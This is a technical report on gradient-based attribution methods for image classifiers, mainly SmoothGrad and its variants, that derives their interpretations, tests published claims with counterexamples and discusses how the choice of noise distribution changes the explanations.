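By Stein's lemma, if the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and independent across features, the mean gradient for feature i equals E[εᵢ f(x + ε)]/σ². Because the noise has mean zero, E[εᵢ f(x + ε)] is the covariance between the noise in feature i and the class score. A pixel therefore has a high SmoothGrad value if the class score tends to be higher in noisy copies where that pixel is brighter.

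The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that estimates based on the right-hand side are unbiased for the gradient of the blurred function but biased for the gradient of the original. The same is true of SmoothGrad, so extra samples do not bring it closer to the raw gradient at x.

The covariance also predicts the score. Suppose that we approximate the noisy scores by a linear function of the noise, b + w₁ε₁ + … + w_dε_d, and choose b and the weights to minimise

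E[(f(x + ε) − b − w₁ε₁ − … − w_dε_d)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[f(x + ε)], the value of the blurred model. Setting the derivative with respect to wᵢ to zero gives

E[εᵢ f(x + ε)] = wᵢσ²

because E[εᵢ] = 0, E[εᵢ²] = σ², and the noise in different features is uncorrelated. Hence wᵢ = E[εᵢ f(x + ε)]/σ², which is SmoothGrad again. The tangent to the blurred model at x is thus the best linear approximation to the original model over the noisy copies.

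The best linear approximation can still fit the score poorly. In the ReLU example, the fitted line is 0.083 + 0.159ε, which explains 37% of the variance of the score. For f(x) = x² at 0, the fitted line is flat and explains none of it. A SmoothGrad map doesn't show how good the fit is. The share of variance explained is easy to estimate from the noisy scores and the map, and reporting it would show readers how much of the model's local behaviour the map captures.

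### Why SmoothGrad agrees with C-LIME

LIME explains a model's output by perturbing the input, recording the model's outputs, and fitting a simple model to them. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) studied C-LIME, a version for continuous features that uses Gaussian noise, fits a linear model by least squares, and drops LIME's distance weighting and complexity penalty. They proved that C-LIME and SmoothGrad have the same limit, even when the noise is correlated across features. For the independent noise used here, the calculation above proves this result.

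Their theorem assumes only that the derivative exists almost everywhere, which is too weak. The step function meets this condition, yet at the step its average derivative is 0 while its regression slope is 0.399. (This counterexample comes from this report, not from their paper.) The function must also have no jumps, so the equivalence holds for ReLU networks but can fail for decision trees.

The exact equivalence between SmoothGrad and C-LIME also holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples. In tests with small networks on three datasets of 2, 11 and 15 features, Agarwal and colleagues found that the two methods agreed closely by about 100 samples. The number of samples their theory requires grows logarithmically with the number of features for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than linearly for C-LIME. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features. If C-LIME fits that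 many weights to 50 noisy copies, infinitely many sets of weights match the data perfectly. SmoothGrad avoids this problem because each backward pass computes all 150,528 derivatives.

### Why SmoothGrad minimises infidelity under Gaussian noise

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (in)fidelity and sensitivity of explanations*, proposed to grade an attribution map by how well it predicts the effect of changing the input. If I is a random change that is subtracted from the input, and Φ is the map, its infidelity is

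E[(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I·Φ is the sum of each feature's change times its score. Lower infidelity is better, and the best map depends on the choice of changes.

Let the changes be Gaussian noise and write I = −ε. The infidelity becomes

E[(f(x + ε) − f(x) − ε·Φ)²]

This is the regression problem above with the intercept fixed at f(x). Because the noise has mean zero, the intercept does not affect the weights, so the solution is the same and SmoothGrad has the lowest possible infidelity. Yeh and colleagues derived the best map for general perturbations and called it only "reminiscent of SmoothGrad". The exact match for Gaussian noise is not in their paper, but it follows from their definition by a short derivation.

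Other methods are optimal for other perturbations, which weakens the endorsement. The raw gradient is optimal when the perturbation is a tiny change to one feature at a time. Occlusion, which scores a feature by the drop in output when it is removed, is optimal when one feature at a time is set to zero. Shapley values, a way of dividing credit from game theory, are optimal for a particular distribution over sets of removed features.

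Yeh and colleagues also measured infidelity on the MNIST handwritten digits, using perturbations that take the input to a noisy reference image. These perturbations do not average to zero, so SmoothGrad is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. It still improved on the raw gradient, with an infidelity of 1.84 compared with 4.12, but a map optimised for these perturbations scored much lower, at 0.51.

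### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

Seo and colleagues used Taylor series to argue that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth" and that VarGrad is independent of the gradient. This seems to contradict the account above.

For a single feature, expand g(x + ε) in powers of ε and average. The odd powers average to zero, while E[ε²] = σ² and E[ε⁴] = 3σ⁴, so

E[g(x + ε)] = g(x) + (σ²/2) g″(x) + (σ⁴/8) g⁗(x) + …

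where g″ and g⁗ are the second and fourth derivatives of the gradient. Seo and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad equals the raw gradient plus a series of higher-order derivatives. They found no term in the series that corresponds to smoothing, and concluded that no smoothing takes place.

But the series as a whole is the smoothing. This is easy to see with the earlier function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(500x), whose gradient is 1 + 5 cos(500x). Differentiating the cosine twice multiplies it by −500², so the series multiplies the ripple by

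1 − a + a²/2 − a³/6 + … = exp(−a), with a = (500σ)²/2

For σ = 0.01, a is 12.5 and the factor is about 0.000004, so the ripple in the gradient shrinks from 5 to about 0.00002 and the SmoothGrad score is 1.00. The higher-order terms are large (the first three are −12.5, 78.1 and −325.5 times the ripple), but their sum cancels the ripple. The series also equals the Gaussian average exactly for polynomials, where it has finitely many terms.

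For ReLU networks, the series fails altogether. At x = −1, every derivative of max(0, x) is zero, so every term is zero, yet SmoothGrad gives 0.159. The theorem of Seo and colleagues assumes a score that can be differentiated several times throughout a region containing all the noisy copies, and a ReLU has a kink in that region. They acknowledged the problem in a footnote and replied that neural networks can approximate any smooth function. That does not help, because two functions can be very close and still have completely different derivatives at a point. Nor does replacing the ReLU with softplus, a common smooth substitute. The gradient of softplus is a logistic curve, and at x = −1 its series diverges for every noise level, even though the Gaussian average is an ordinary number between 0 and 1. (The tests in this paragraph and the previous one are derived here.)

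SmoothGrad also makes the gradient smooth in the usual sense that the map changes gradually with the input. The raw gradient of max(0, x) jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. With σ = 1, SmoothGrad rises continuously from 0.159 at x = −1 to 0.5 at x = 0 and 0.841 at x = 1. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) shows in general that if a score changes by at most L per unit of distance, its SmoothGrad map changes by at most L/σ per unit. Agarwal and colleagues state a limit half as large, but f(x) = |x| is a counterexample. Its slope is never steeper than 1, so L = 1, but its SmoothGrad map changes at a rate of 0.80/σ at zero, above their limit of 0.5/σ. Their proof appears to drop a factor of two.

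This stability is useful against attacks that make tiny changes to an image to alter its attribution map while leaving the predicted class the same. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues ran such attacks on three image datasets and found SmoothGrad more robust than raw gradients and Integrated Gradients on most measures. However, stability is not evidence of correctness, since a map that is the same for every input is perfectly stable, as Yeh and colleagues noted.

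The first claim of Seo and colleagues is based on a sound observation. SmoothGrad depends on how the model behaves at some distance from x, so it does not recover a clean version of the gradient at x. In the ReLU example, the entire score of 0.159 comes from noisy copies on the other side of the kink.

### Is VarGrad independent of the gradient?

The claim about VarGrad is right in the sense that VarGrad does not depend on any part of the gradient that is the same at all noisy copies. No Taylor series is needed to show this. Adding the linear term 7x₁ to the model's score, for example, raises every noisy derivative for feature 1 by 7 but leaves their variance unchanged.

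The formula that Seo and colleagues derived for VarGrad is wrong in general, though. Suppose that the gradient is g(x) = x + x³, and take x = 0 and σ = 1. The true variance is

E[(ε + ε³)²] = E[ε²] + 2E[ε⁴] + E[ε⁶] = 1 + 6 + 15 = 22

Their formula adds the variances of the separate terms, 1 and 15, to get 16. It leaves out the covariance between ε and ε³, which contributes the missing 6. (This check is also made here.)

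Their further claim that the result of VarGrad is "not related to the saliency map", meaning the raw gradient map, is too strong. For a single ReLU, the noisy derivative is 1 with some probability q and 0 otherwise, so SmoothGrad is q and VarGrad is q(1 − q), a function of SmoothGrad. VarGrad is largest at the kink, where q is one half, and close to zero far from it on either side. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* accordingly describes VarGrad as highlighting regions where the gradient is highly sensitive to noise.

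The regression argument makes this more exact. Apply it to the derivative gᵢ instead of to the score. The slopes of the best linear fit are now the second derivatives of the blurred model, and the variance of gᵢ is at least the variance of that fit:

VarGradᵢ ≥ σ² Σⱼ (∂²f_σ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)²

VarGrad is therefore large whenever the blurred model is strongly curved in a direction involving feature i. In the ReLU example at x = −1, VarGrad is 0.133, and the curvature of 0.242 implies a lower bound of 0.059. The inequality behind this bound is derived here from standard results. The rest of the variance comes from changes in the gradient that a linear fit does not capture.

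### The three summaries side by side

VarGrad is the mean of the squared gradients minus the square of the mean gradient, so SmoothGrad-Squared equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad. In the earlier example with four noisy copies, feature A has a SmoothGrad score of 1 and a VarGrad score of 2.5, so its SmoothGrad-Squared score is 1² + 2.5 = 3.5.

| Function and input | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
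|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x, any input | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| x², at 0 | 0 | 0 | 4σ² | 4σ² |
| 3\|x\|, at 0 | undefined | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| max(0, x), at −1 with σ = 1 | 0 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.133 |
| x + 0.01 sin(500x), at 0 with σ = 0.01 | 6 | 1.00 | 13.5 | 12.5 |

For x² at x = 0, the noisy derivative is 2ε, which has mean 0 and variance 4σ². SmoothGrad-Squared gives the same score, 9, to a constant slope of 3 and to a slope that switches between 3 and −3. A reader therefore can't tell from the score whether increasing the feature consistently raises the model's output or raises and lowers it equally often.

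The last row shows a greater difficulty, because the ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01 but contributes 12.5 of the 13.5 in the SmoothGrad-Squared score. Smilkov and colleagues introduced averaging to remove this kind of fluctuation, and SmoothGrad does remove it. VarGrad measures only the fluctuation, and SmoothGrad-Squared includes all of it. If one accepts their reason for averaging, it counts against the two variants that did so well on the ROAR benchmark.

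The identity may also explain why those variants scored so similarly there. If the variance of the derivative is much larger than its squared mean for most pixels, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad rank pixels in nearly the same order. This conjecture is easy to test, since both terms can be computed from the same samples.

Sarpong and Commey write that SmoothGrad and VarGrad can both be viewed as estimates of the gradient of a noise-smoothed model. VarGrad does not estimate this gradient, as the first row of the table shows. The smoothed version of 3x has a slope of 3, but VarGrad is 0.

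They are right, however, that taking absolute values before averaging breaks the blurred-model identity. For f(x) = −3x, the average absolute derivative is 3, while the blurred model has a slope of −3. For x² at 0, the average of |2ε| is 1.60σ, while the blurred model is flat. One might hope that the absolute version is the gradient of some other function, but in general there is none. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. The average absolute derivatives are E|x₂ + ε₂| for feature 1 and E|x₁ + ε₁| for feature 2. If they were the partial derivatives of one function, the rate at which the first changes with x₂ would equal the rate at which the second changes with x₁. The first rate depends only on x₂ and the second only on x₁, and they differ whenever x₁ and x₂ do. The same test rules out SmoothGrad-Squared, whose scores here are x₂² + σ² and x₁² + σ². (Both applications of the test are made here.)

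The Poincaré inequality links SmoothGrad-Squared to the variance of the model's output. But Mehrpanah and colleagues also proved that the method's maps can contradict each other when the noise settings change.

### From a slope to importance

SmoothGrad meets the first of the four requirements for a theoretical foundation because it estimates a known quantity, the gradient of the blurred model, or equivalently the slope of the best linear fit to the noisy scores. Each noise level σ defines a different blurred model, so this quantity is fully specified only when σ is given.

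It is still an open question why this slope should count as importance. For a linear model, SmoothGrad returns the weights, but the derivations don't establish whether a user should want the weights or the contributions to the score. SmoothGrad also assigns 0 to the only feature of f(x) = x² at x = 0, because the positive and negative slopes cancel. That is the right value for a slope, but it needs some defence as a measure of importance, since the output depends only on that feature.

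Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) partly defend SmoothGrad in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. They show that eight explanation methods, including SmoothGrad, LIME and Integrated Gradients, all fit a linear model to the classifier but differ in the perturbed inputs they use and how they measure error. SmoothGrad uses Gaussian noise and makes the linear model's gradient match the classifier's as closely as possible on average. The paper also proposes, as a minimum standard, that an explanation should recover the classifier when the classifier is itself linear. SmoothGrad meets this standard. VarGrad fails it because it returns 0 for 3x, and SmoothGrad-Squared fails because it returns 9 for both 3x and −3x.

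Han and colleagues proved that if a simple explanation approximates a more complex model well in one neighbourhood, it does badly in some other neighbourhood. They concluded that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone specifies the neighbourhood. A regression result can therefore justify SmoothGrad to a user who already cares about small, independent Gaussian changes to every pixel, but it gives no reason to care about them.

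A small experiment by Yeh and colleagues suggests that the choice of perturbation matters a lot. They made images with a photograph of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one model that relied on the photograph and one that relied on the caption. Sixteen people saw attribution maps and tried to tell which half a model was using. They were right 50% of the time with SmoothGrad, 47% with the raw gradient and 53% with Integrated Gradients. With only 32 answers per method, all three scores are within one answer of what guessing would give. People were right 88% of the time with a map optimised for changes to an entire half of the image. Unlike independent noise in every pixel, those changes matched the question people had to answer.

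## How the choice of noise changes the explanation

A SmoothGrad score is an average slope over many changes to the input. The noise distribution determines which changes count and how heavily, so changing the noise changes what the score measures. For example, a single ReLU, max(0, x), is off at x = −1 and on at x = 1. SmoothGrad gives 0.00 and 1.00 at these two inputs with σ = 0.1, 0.16 and 0.84 with σ = 1, and 0.46 and 0.54 with σ = 10. All six values are correct averages, but those for σ = 0.1 show whether the unit is on at each input, while those for σ = 10 barely distinguish the inputs, because in both cases about half of the noisy copies land on each side of the kink.

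### Steadier maps, further from the raw gradient

*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, by Zhuorui Ye and Farzan Farnia, treats the choice of noise level as a trade-off between stability and fidelity. A method is stable if networks trained on slightly different data give similar maps. It has high fidelity if its maps stay close to the raw gradient.

To define stability, they measure how far one network's map lies from the average map over all possible training sets. The stability error is the largest expected change in this distance when one training example is replaced by another. They prove an upper bound on this error for raw gradients, and a second one for SmoothGrad that equals the first multiplied by

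(K/σ)^(1/(1 + βc))

Here K depends on the size of the network's weights, β limits how quickly the gradient of the training loss can change as the weights change, and c sets the size of the training steps. More noise lowers the bound, but sometimes only slightly. The paper's introduction describes an improvement by a factor of 1/σ, which the theorem gives only when βc is close to zero. Doubling σ divides the bound by 1.41 if βc = 1, but by only 1.07 if βc = 9. When σ is smaller than K, the factor exceeds 1 and the guarantee for SmoothGrad is weaker than the one for raw gradients.

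Fidelity has a simpler bound. The distance between the SmoothGrad map and the raw gradient is at most Λσ√d, where Λ again depends on the weights and d is the number of features. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is 388. A bound of this kind requires a gradient that changes gradually, so it cannot cover ReLU networks. For max(0, x) with x just below zero, the raw gradient is 0 but SmoothGrad is almost 0.5, however small σ is, provided that x is close enough to the kink. (This counterexample is derived here.)

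The experiments used ReLU networks but still support the trade-off. Ye and Farnia trained pairs of networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and compared their maps of the same test images. As σ grew, the two networks' maps became more similar to each other and less similar to the unsmoothed maps.

Distance is a doubtful measure of stability, though, because it also falls when every map shrinks towards zero. By the covariance formula for SmoothGrad, if the class score always lies between −B and B, the length of the map is at most B/σ, so enough noise brings all maps close to zero and hence to one another. The overlap between the top-ranked pixels does not have this problem. For two ResNet-50 networks trained on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images, noise at 15% of the pixel range raised the overlap of the top 500 pixels from 0.061 to 0.122, measured as shared pixels divided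 by all pixels in either set. That is roughly 57 shared pixels without noise and 109 with it, compared with about 5 for two random choices. Noise therefore made the top pixels more consistent, but nearly four fifths of them still differed between the two networks, which had learned the same task.

Smoothing also increased this overlap when the two networks had different training recipes or architectures. It did not always increase similarity on a second measure, which compares the visual structure of two maps. For one pair of modern architectures, the similarity of gradient maps stayed at 0.201, and that of Integrated Gradients maps fell from 0.268 to 0.242.

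Ye and Farnia suggest that the right compromise depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a particular network needs an explanation that is faithful to that network, including its quirks, while someone using networks to discover which parts of a medical scan indicate a disease needs one that would still hold after retraining.

Their definition of fidelity treats the raw gradient as correct, the assumption that SmoothGrad was meant to question. For the rippled line x + 0.01 sin(500x) at x = 0, SmoothGrad's value of 1.00 describes the trend better than the raw gradient of 6, but by this definition it has an error of 5. The bounds show what a user gains and loses by adding noise, but not how to weigh the gain against the loss.

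### Noise as a filter

Mehrpanah and colleagues describe the effect of σ in more detail by treating the model as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The waves run along the value of a pixel, from dark to bright, not across the picture. A high frequency means the class score rises and falls many times as one pixel brightens.

Consider one wave, sin(kx), at x = 0. As with the ripple in x + 0.01 sin(500x), differentiating multiplies its size by k, and averaging over Gaussian noise then multiplies it by exp(−k²σ²/2), which is close to 1 for slow waves and close to 0 for fast ones. Together,

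SmoothGrad of sin(kx) at 0 = k exp(−k²σ²/2)

With σ = 0.1, this is 0.995 for k = 1, 6.07 for k = 10, and practically zero for k = 100. Engineers call such a combination a band-pass filter because it suppresses very slow and very fast variation and lets through the variation in between.

According to the formula, SmoothGrad responds most strongly at k = 1/σ, which corresponds to a wave of length 2πσ. Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise levels of 10 to 20% of the pixel range. At those levels, by our calculation, the strongest response is to waves 63 to 126% as long as the range. The recommended settings therefore measure broad trends as a single pixel goes from dark to bright. A user interested in the effect of slightly brightening a pixel would need much less noise.

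### Testing the formula for SmoothGrad-Squared

Mehrpanah and colleagues claim that SmoothGrad-Squared is a band-pass filter too. In the notation used here, their formula weights the strength of each wave by k² exp(−2k²σ²), so fast waves should disappear from the score as σ grows.

The function f(z) = sin(10z) at z = 0 with σ = 1 provides a test. The derivative is 10 cos(10z), and SmoothGrad is 10 exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²¹. For SmoothGrad-Squared, the identity cos²θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2 gives

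E[100 cos²(10ε)] = 50 + 50 E[cos(20ε)]

= 50 + 50 exp(−200)

≈ 50

The claimed filter would multiply this wave by exp(−200) and leave essentially nothing. In the exact answer that factor applies to only half of the score. Squaring turns an oscillation around zero into a constant plus an oscillation twice as fast, and averaging removes the oscillation but not the constant. (This test, like the other checks of the formula below, is made here.)

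With a small change, the example fits two assumptions that the paper's appendix makes in the derivation. The first is that the model has a Fourier transform, the standard tool for splitting a function into waves. A sine that continues forever does not have one in the ordinary sense, but multiplying it by exp(−z²/20000) makes it die away far from zero, which gives it one. The score stays at about 50, since noise with σ = 1 almost never reaches that far. The second assumption is that the model's response is linear in the noise distribution, which the appendix calls a strong assumption that depends on the noise staying close to the input. The sine satisfies it because the average of any function over noise is linear in the noise distribution.

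The derivation and the example diverge at one step. SmoothGrad-Squared multiplies the squared gradient at each point by the noise density p at that point, which is the same as multiplying the gradient by √p and then squaring. The appendix instead uses a convolution, which takes a sliding weighted average of the gradient with √p as the weights, then squares the result and sums it over all positions. Its formula therefore averages before squaring, and that order does remove fast waves.

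The formula also implies that SmoothGrad-Squared would give every photograph the same map, which is a second sign that something is wrong. The formula depends on the model only through its power spectrum, the squared strength of each wave, and shifting a function sideways leaves its power spectrum unchanged. The appendix notes that, without noise, the result similarly has the same form wherever the input lies. It calls this counterintuitive and attributes it to placing the origin at the input being explained.

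Mehrpanah and colleagues give one argument for squaring that does not rely on the formula. When the noise is symmetric around the input, SmoothGrad misses the part of the model that is also symmetric around the input, such as x² at 0. They think an attribution should include this part. Squaring includes it, but also keeps the rapid fluctuation.

### Noise levels that contradict each other

Mehrpanah and colleagues also proved that SmoothGrad-Squared can rank two pixels one way at one noise level and the other way at another. Their proof uses the faulty formula, but the conclusion is true. Take

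f(x₁, x₂) = sin(x₁) + 0.12 sin(10x₂)

at the input (0, 0). The first feature has a slow effect on the score and the second a fast, weak one. Exact calculation gives these scores:

| Noise level | SmoothGrad, x₁ | SmoothGrad, x₂ | SmoothGrad-Squared, x₁ | SmoothGrad-Squared, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| σ = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| σ = 1 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

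With SmoothGrad, the ranking changes once, when the slow feature replaces the fast one in first place, as the filter account predicts. With SmoothGrad-Squared, it changes twice, and the fast feature is first again at σ = 1. On real images, Mehrpanah and colleagues show that SmoothGrad-Squared maps of a ResNet-50 look quite different at different noise levels, and that some pixels in SmoothGrad maps change sign.

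The first of the two proposed remedies is a rule meant to find the noise level σ whose filter best matches the model's power spectrum. In practice, this means computing the total SmoothGrad-Squared score at many noise levels, multiplying each total by σ^2.5, and choosing the σ with the largest product.

The rule has the same problem as the formula. For sin(10z) at 0, the formula predicts that the product peaks at σ = 0.079. But the actual score never falls below 50, so the product keeps growing as σ increases, and the rule selects the largest noise level available. It also selects the largest level for a linear model, whose score does not depend on σ.

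The method limits σ in two ways. It mixes the image with noise instead of adding noise to it, so the image fades as σ rises, and it sets a maximum σ by tracking how uncertain the network's predictions are. Uncertainty should keep rising as the image fades, but for ResNet-50 on ImageNet it rises and then falls, probably because the network becomes overconfident on inputs unlike its training data. The method sets the maximum just before this fall. For one example image, the rule for choosing σ picked half of the maximum. Such a peak shows that the network's squared gradients shrink quickly once enough noise replaces the image, which is not good evidence that the noise matches the frequencies the model uses.

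Their second remedy, SpectralLens, averages SmoothGrad-Squared maps over noise levels drawn uniformly between zero and the maximum, so the user does not have to pick one σ. Drawing a random σ and then Gaussian noise at that level is equivalent to drawing from a single, different noise distribution. SpectralLens is SmoothGrad-Squared with that distribution, and its ranking depends on the range of σ. In the example with two sines, averaging over σ from 0 to 1 gives 0.80 for x₁ and 0.77 for x₂. Averaging from 0 to 2 gives 0.66 and 0.74, which reverses the order.

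They tested both remedies with insertion and deletion curves, on a ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer, a network with a different architecture. These are the deletion scores on ImageNet, where lower is better:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, σ at 10% of the range | 0.157 | 0.209 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, σ chosen for each image | 0.187 | 0.170 |
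| SpectralLens | 0.169 | 0.149 |

On the transformer, both remedies improved on the fixed noise level, and choosing σ for each image also raised the insertion score from 0.375 to 0.412. On ResNet-50, both made deletion worse, and the chosen σ did worse than plain SmoothGrad. On Food-101, Mehrpanah and colleagues report an advantage for the chosen σ, which they attribute to its ability to adapt to the dataset. The remedies help in some settings, but not reliably enough to count as evidence for the theory behind them.

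SmoothGrad-Squared scored better than SmoothGrad at nearly every noise level tested on ImageNet. But SmoothGrad's pixels were ranked by the negative of their attribution values, because the formula used for the mean gradient begins with a minus sign. That sign cancels another inside the formula, so it gives no reason to reverse the ranking. For example, the formula correctly gives a positive slope for sin(z) at 0. With the ordinary ranking, SmoothGrad might have scored better or worse.

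### Smoothing the network instead

If the speckle in a raw gradient map comes from the network itself, averaging hides a real property of it. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) take this view in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, arguing that ReLU networks do rely on sharp transitions and that SmoothGrad gets a simpler map by explaining a smoother surrogate, the blurred model.

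They measure complexity by the expected frequency of a map. Frequency here has its more familiar meaning of variation across the width and height of the picture, so a speckled map has a higher expected frequency than a smooth one. They call the loss of faithfulness the explanation gap, and define it as the difference in expected frequency between the surrogate's map and the original network's map.

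They then replace each ReLU in the network with a version blurred by a Gaussian, which rounds off the kink, and train from scratch. They train ten networks per setting on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Rounder units give raw gradient maps with a lower expected frequency on average. A user who can choose the network before training can therefore get a fairly clean map without averaging over noisy inputs, but the map explains only the new network, not an existing one.

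The explanation gap is a rather weak test of faithfulness because it compares only one number per map. An upside-down copy of a map highlights the wrong pixels but has the same expected frequency, so the gap between the two is zero. This example follows from the definition and is not in the paper. The gap measures how much speckle a method has removed. Like the fidelity error of Ye and Farnia, it takes the raw gradient as the standard.

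### Noise outside the range of pixel values

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it can push pixel values outside the valid range, making them darker than black or brighter than white. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in SmoothGrad's noisy copies. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 50 noisy copies of each and σ set to 20% of the pixel range. Every photograph was affected, and 12.62% of all noisy pixel values fell outside the range.

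A mid-grey pixel is 2.5 standard deviations from either limit of the valid range, so only 1.2% of its noisy values fall outside that range, compared with half for a pure black or pure white pixel. A large share of the gradients in a SmoothGrad average can therefore come from images that no camera could produce.

AdaptGrad limits out-of-range values by giving each pixel its own noise level. The standard deviation σ is the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer end of the valid range, divided by a constant. At the recommended setting, the constant is 2.24, so a mid-grey pixel gets a σ of 22% of the range, slightly more than before. At most 2.5% of any pixel's noisy values then fall outside the range.

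AdaptGrad adds no noise to a pure black or white pixel. This may matter for images such as a black ball on a white background, where it would return the raw gradient, including the speckle. Scores also differ in meaning from pixel to pixel, since the score for a grey pixel describes large changes to that pixel and the score for a nearly black one describes tiny changes.

The AdaptGrad paper attributes the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps after many samples to out-of-range values, and defines the method's "inherent noise" as the probability of such values. The 12.62% figure therefore measures how often samples leave the permitted range, not how much speckle they cause. Keeping samples inside the range doesn't make them realistic, because noise that is independent at each pixel produces grain that photographs do not normally contain. Mehrpanah and colleagues list this among the limits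 of their own framework. One alternative is to give the noise the same correlations between pixels as the data.

### Whether any result singles out one distribution

A set of axioms can sometimes settle a choice by showing that only one candidate satisfies them all. The developers of AdaptGrad attempted an axiomatic treatment in a separate paper, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*. They start from mollifiers, functions that mathematicians use to smooth other functions by averaging. Their definition has three conditions:

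1. The function is zero outside some bounded region.
2. Its total area is 1.
3. As its width shrinks to zero, it concentrates at a single point, so that averaging with it returns the original function.

Sampling provably converges to the gradient of the smoothed model. SmoothGrad can be treated as the special case with a Gaussian mollifier. NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of its input, can be treated as another special case.

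The conditions do not quite fit the methods they are meant to cover. The first requires the function to be zero outside a bounded region. A Gaussian density is never exactly zero, so it fails this condition, although the paper states that it satisfies all three. The paper later narrows the choice to functions that are symmetric and positive everywhere, which also contradicts the first condition. Both observations are this report's own. Dropping the first condition would fix both problems without much harm to the rest.

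The repaired conditions still allow almost any noise distribution. The axiomatization paper presents this as an advantage because it makes new methods possible, and it constructs five examples, including the Gaussian and a flat distribution. Its axioms describe what it means to smooth a function but include no requirement about importance, so they cannot be used to identify which noise distribution gives the best measure of importance.

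The shape of the noise can matter as much as its size. For sin(10z) at 0, the raw gradient is 10. Uniform noise between −0.45 and 0.45 gives an average gradient of −2.17, while Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gives 0.34. The negative value is a correct average slope, because the function is lower at 0.45 than at −0.45. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved a similar result for the uniform averaging in Integrated Gradients, and concluded that a negative score need not indicate a negative contribution. Gaussian noise never reverses the sign of a single sine wave's gradient, and the same is true of many other distributions, such as the triangular.

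None of these papers singles out one noise distribution, but two standard mathematical facts favour the Gaussian under particular requirements. First, the average gradient equals the slope of the best linear fit for every smooth model only if the noise is Gaussian. The derivation uses integration by parts and needs a density that satisfies p′(t) = −(t/σ²) p(t), which only the Gaussian does. Second, only Gaussian noise is both independent across features and equally likely to point in every direction, a result that goes back to James Clerk Maxwell.

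Neither requirement is obviously desirable for images. An average gradient can be useful without matching a regression slope, and neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to change together, which is a reason to prefer some directions over others. Both requirements can be met at any value of σ, so they don't help in choosing a noise level.

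## Functional entropy and functional Fisher information as a basis for attribution

SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad began as recipes for combining noisy gradients, and researchers worked out later what the results measure. Gat and colleagues instead started with functional entropy, a measure of how much a function varies under noise, and used a known inequality to derive a score for each feature.

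Their function f(z) is the softmax probability that the classifier gives one label on input z. Z = x + ε is a noisy copy of the input x. The noise ε is Gaussian and independent across features, with standard deviation σ, except near the end, where the noise is correlated. The mean output m = E[f(Z)] is also the value of the blurred model at x. The derivatives gᵢ are of the probability, not of a logit. All logarithms are natural.

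### The functional entropy of a class probability

The functional entropy of f is

Ent(f) = E[f(Z) log(f(Z)/m)] = E[f(Z) log f(Z)] − m log m

Because u log u is convex, its average is at least its value at the average u, so Ent(f) is never negative. It is zero only if f is constant. A classifier that outputs 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog on every noisy copy has the highest possible Shannon entropy over the two labels, but its functional entropy is zero because the noise never changes the output. A classifier that always outputs 0.99 for cat also has zero functional entropy.

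For an invented example with some variation, suppose that the classifier gives one pair of probabilities on half of the noisy copies and another pair on the other half:

| Label | First half | Second half | Mean output | Functional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.029 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.073 |

Both probabilities change by 0.4, but the entropy for dog is 2.5 times as large as the entropy for cat because functional entropy is sensitive to relative changes. The dog probability changes by a factor of five, while the cat probability changes by a factor of less than two.

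### What the label reveals about the noise

Functional entropy has an interpretation in terms of Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose that someone draws a noisy copy, runs the classifier on it, and picks a label at random with the probabilities that the classifier gives. Before anyone sees the label, the noisy copy has the Gaussian density p(z). After learning that the label is "cat", an observer should give more weight to copies on which "cat" was likely. By Bayes' rule, the updated density is

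q(z) = p(z) f(z) / m

Its divergence from the original density is

D(q‖p) = ∫ q(z) log(q(z)/p(z)) dz

= (1/m) ∫ p(z) f(z) log(f(z)/m) dz

= Ent(f)/m

and therefore

Ent(f) = m D(q‖p)

Functional entropy is thus the probability of the label multiplied by the information the label gives about which noisy copy the classifier saw. In the example, learning "cat" raises the probability of the first half from 0.5 to 0.643, a divergence of 0.041 nats. Multiplying this by 0.7 gives 0.029, as in the table.

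The identity in the 2022 paper lacks the factor m. Gat and colleagues assume "for clarity" that the mean output is 1, take p(z)f(z) as the updated density, and conclude that functional entropy equals the divergence. But a probability never exceeds 1, so its mean can be 1 only if the classifier is certain of the label on every noisy copy, and then both sides of the identity are zero. In their conference talk slides, they give the same identity without mentioning the assumption. Zahm, Cui and colleagues had already used the correct normalisation in *Certified dimension reduction in nonlinear Bayesian inverse problems* (2018), where they treat a non-negative function as a likelihood that turns one distribution into another and divide by the mean.

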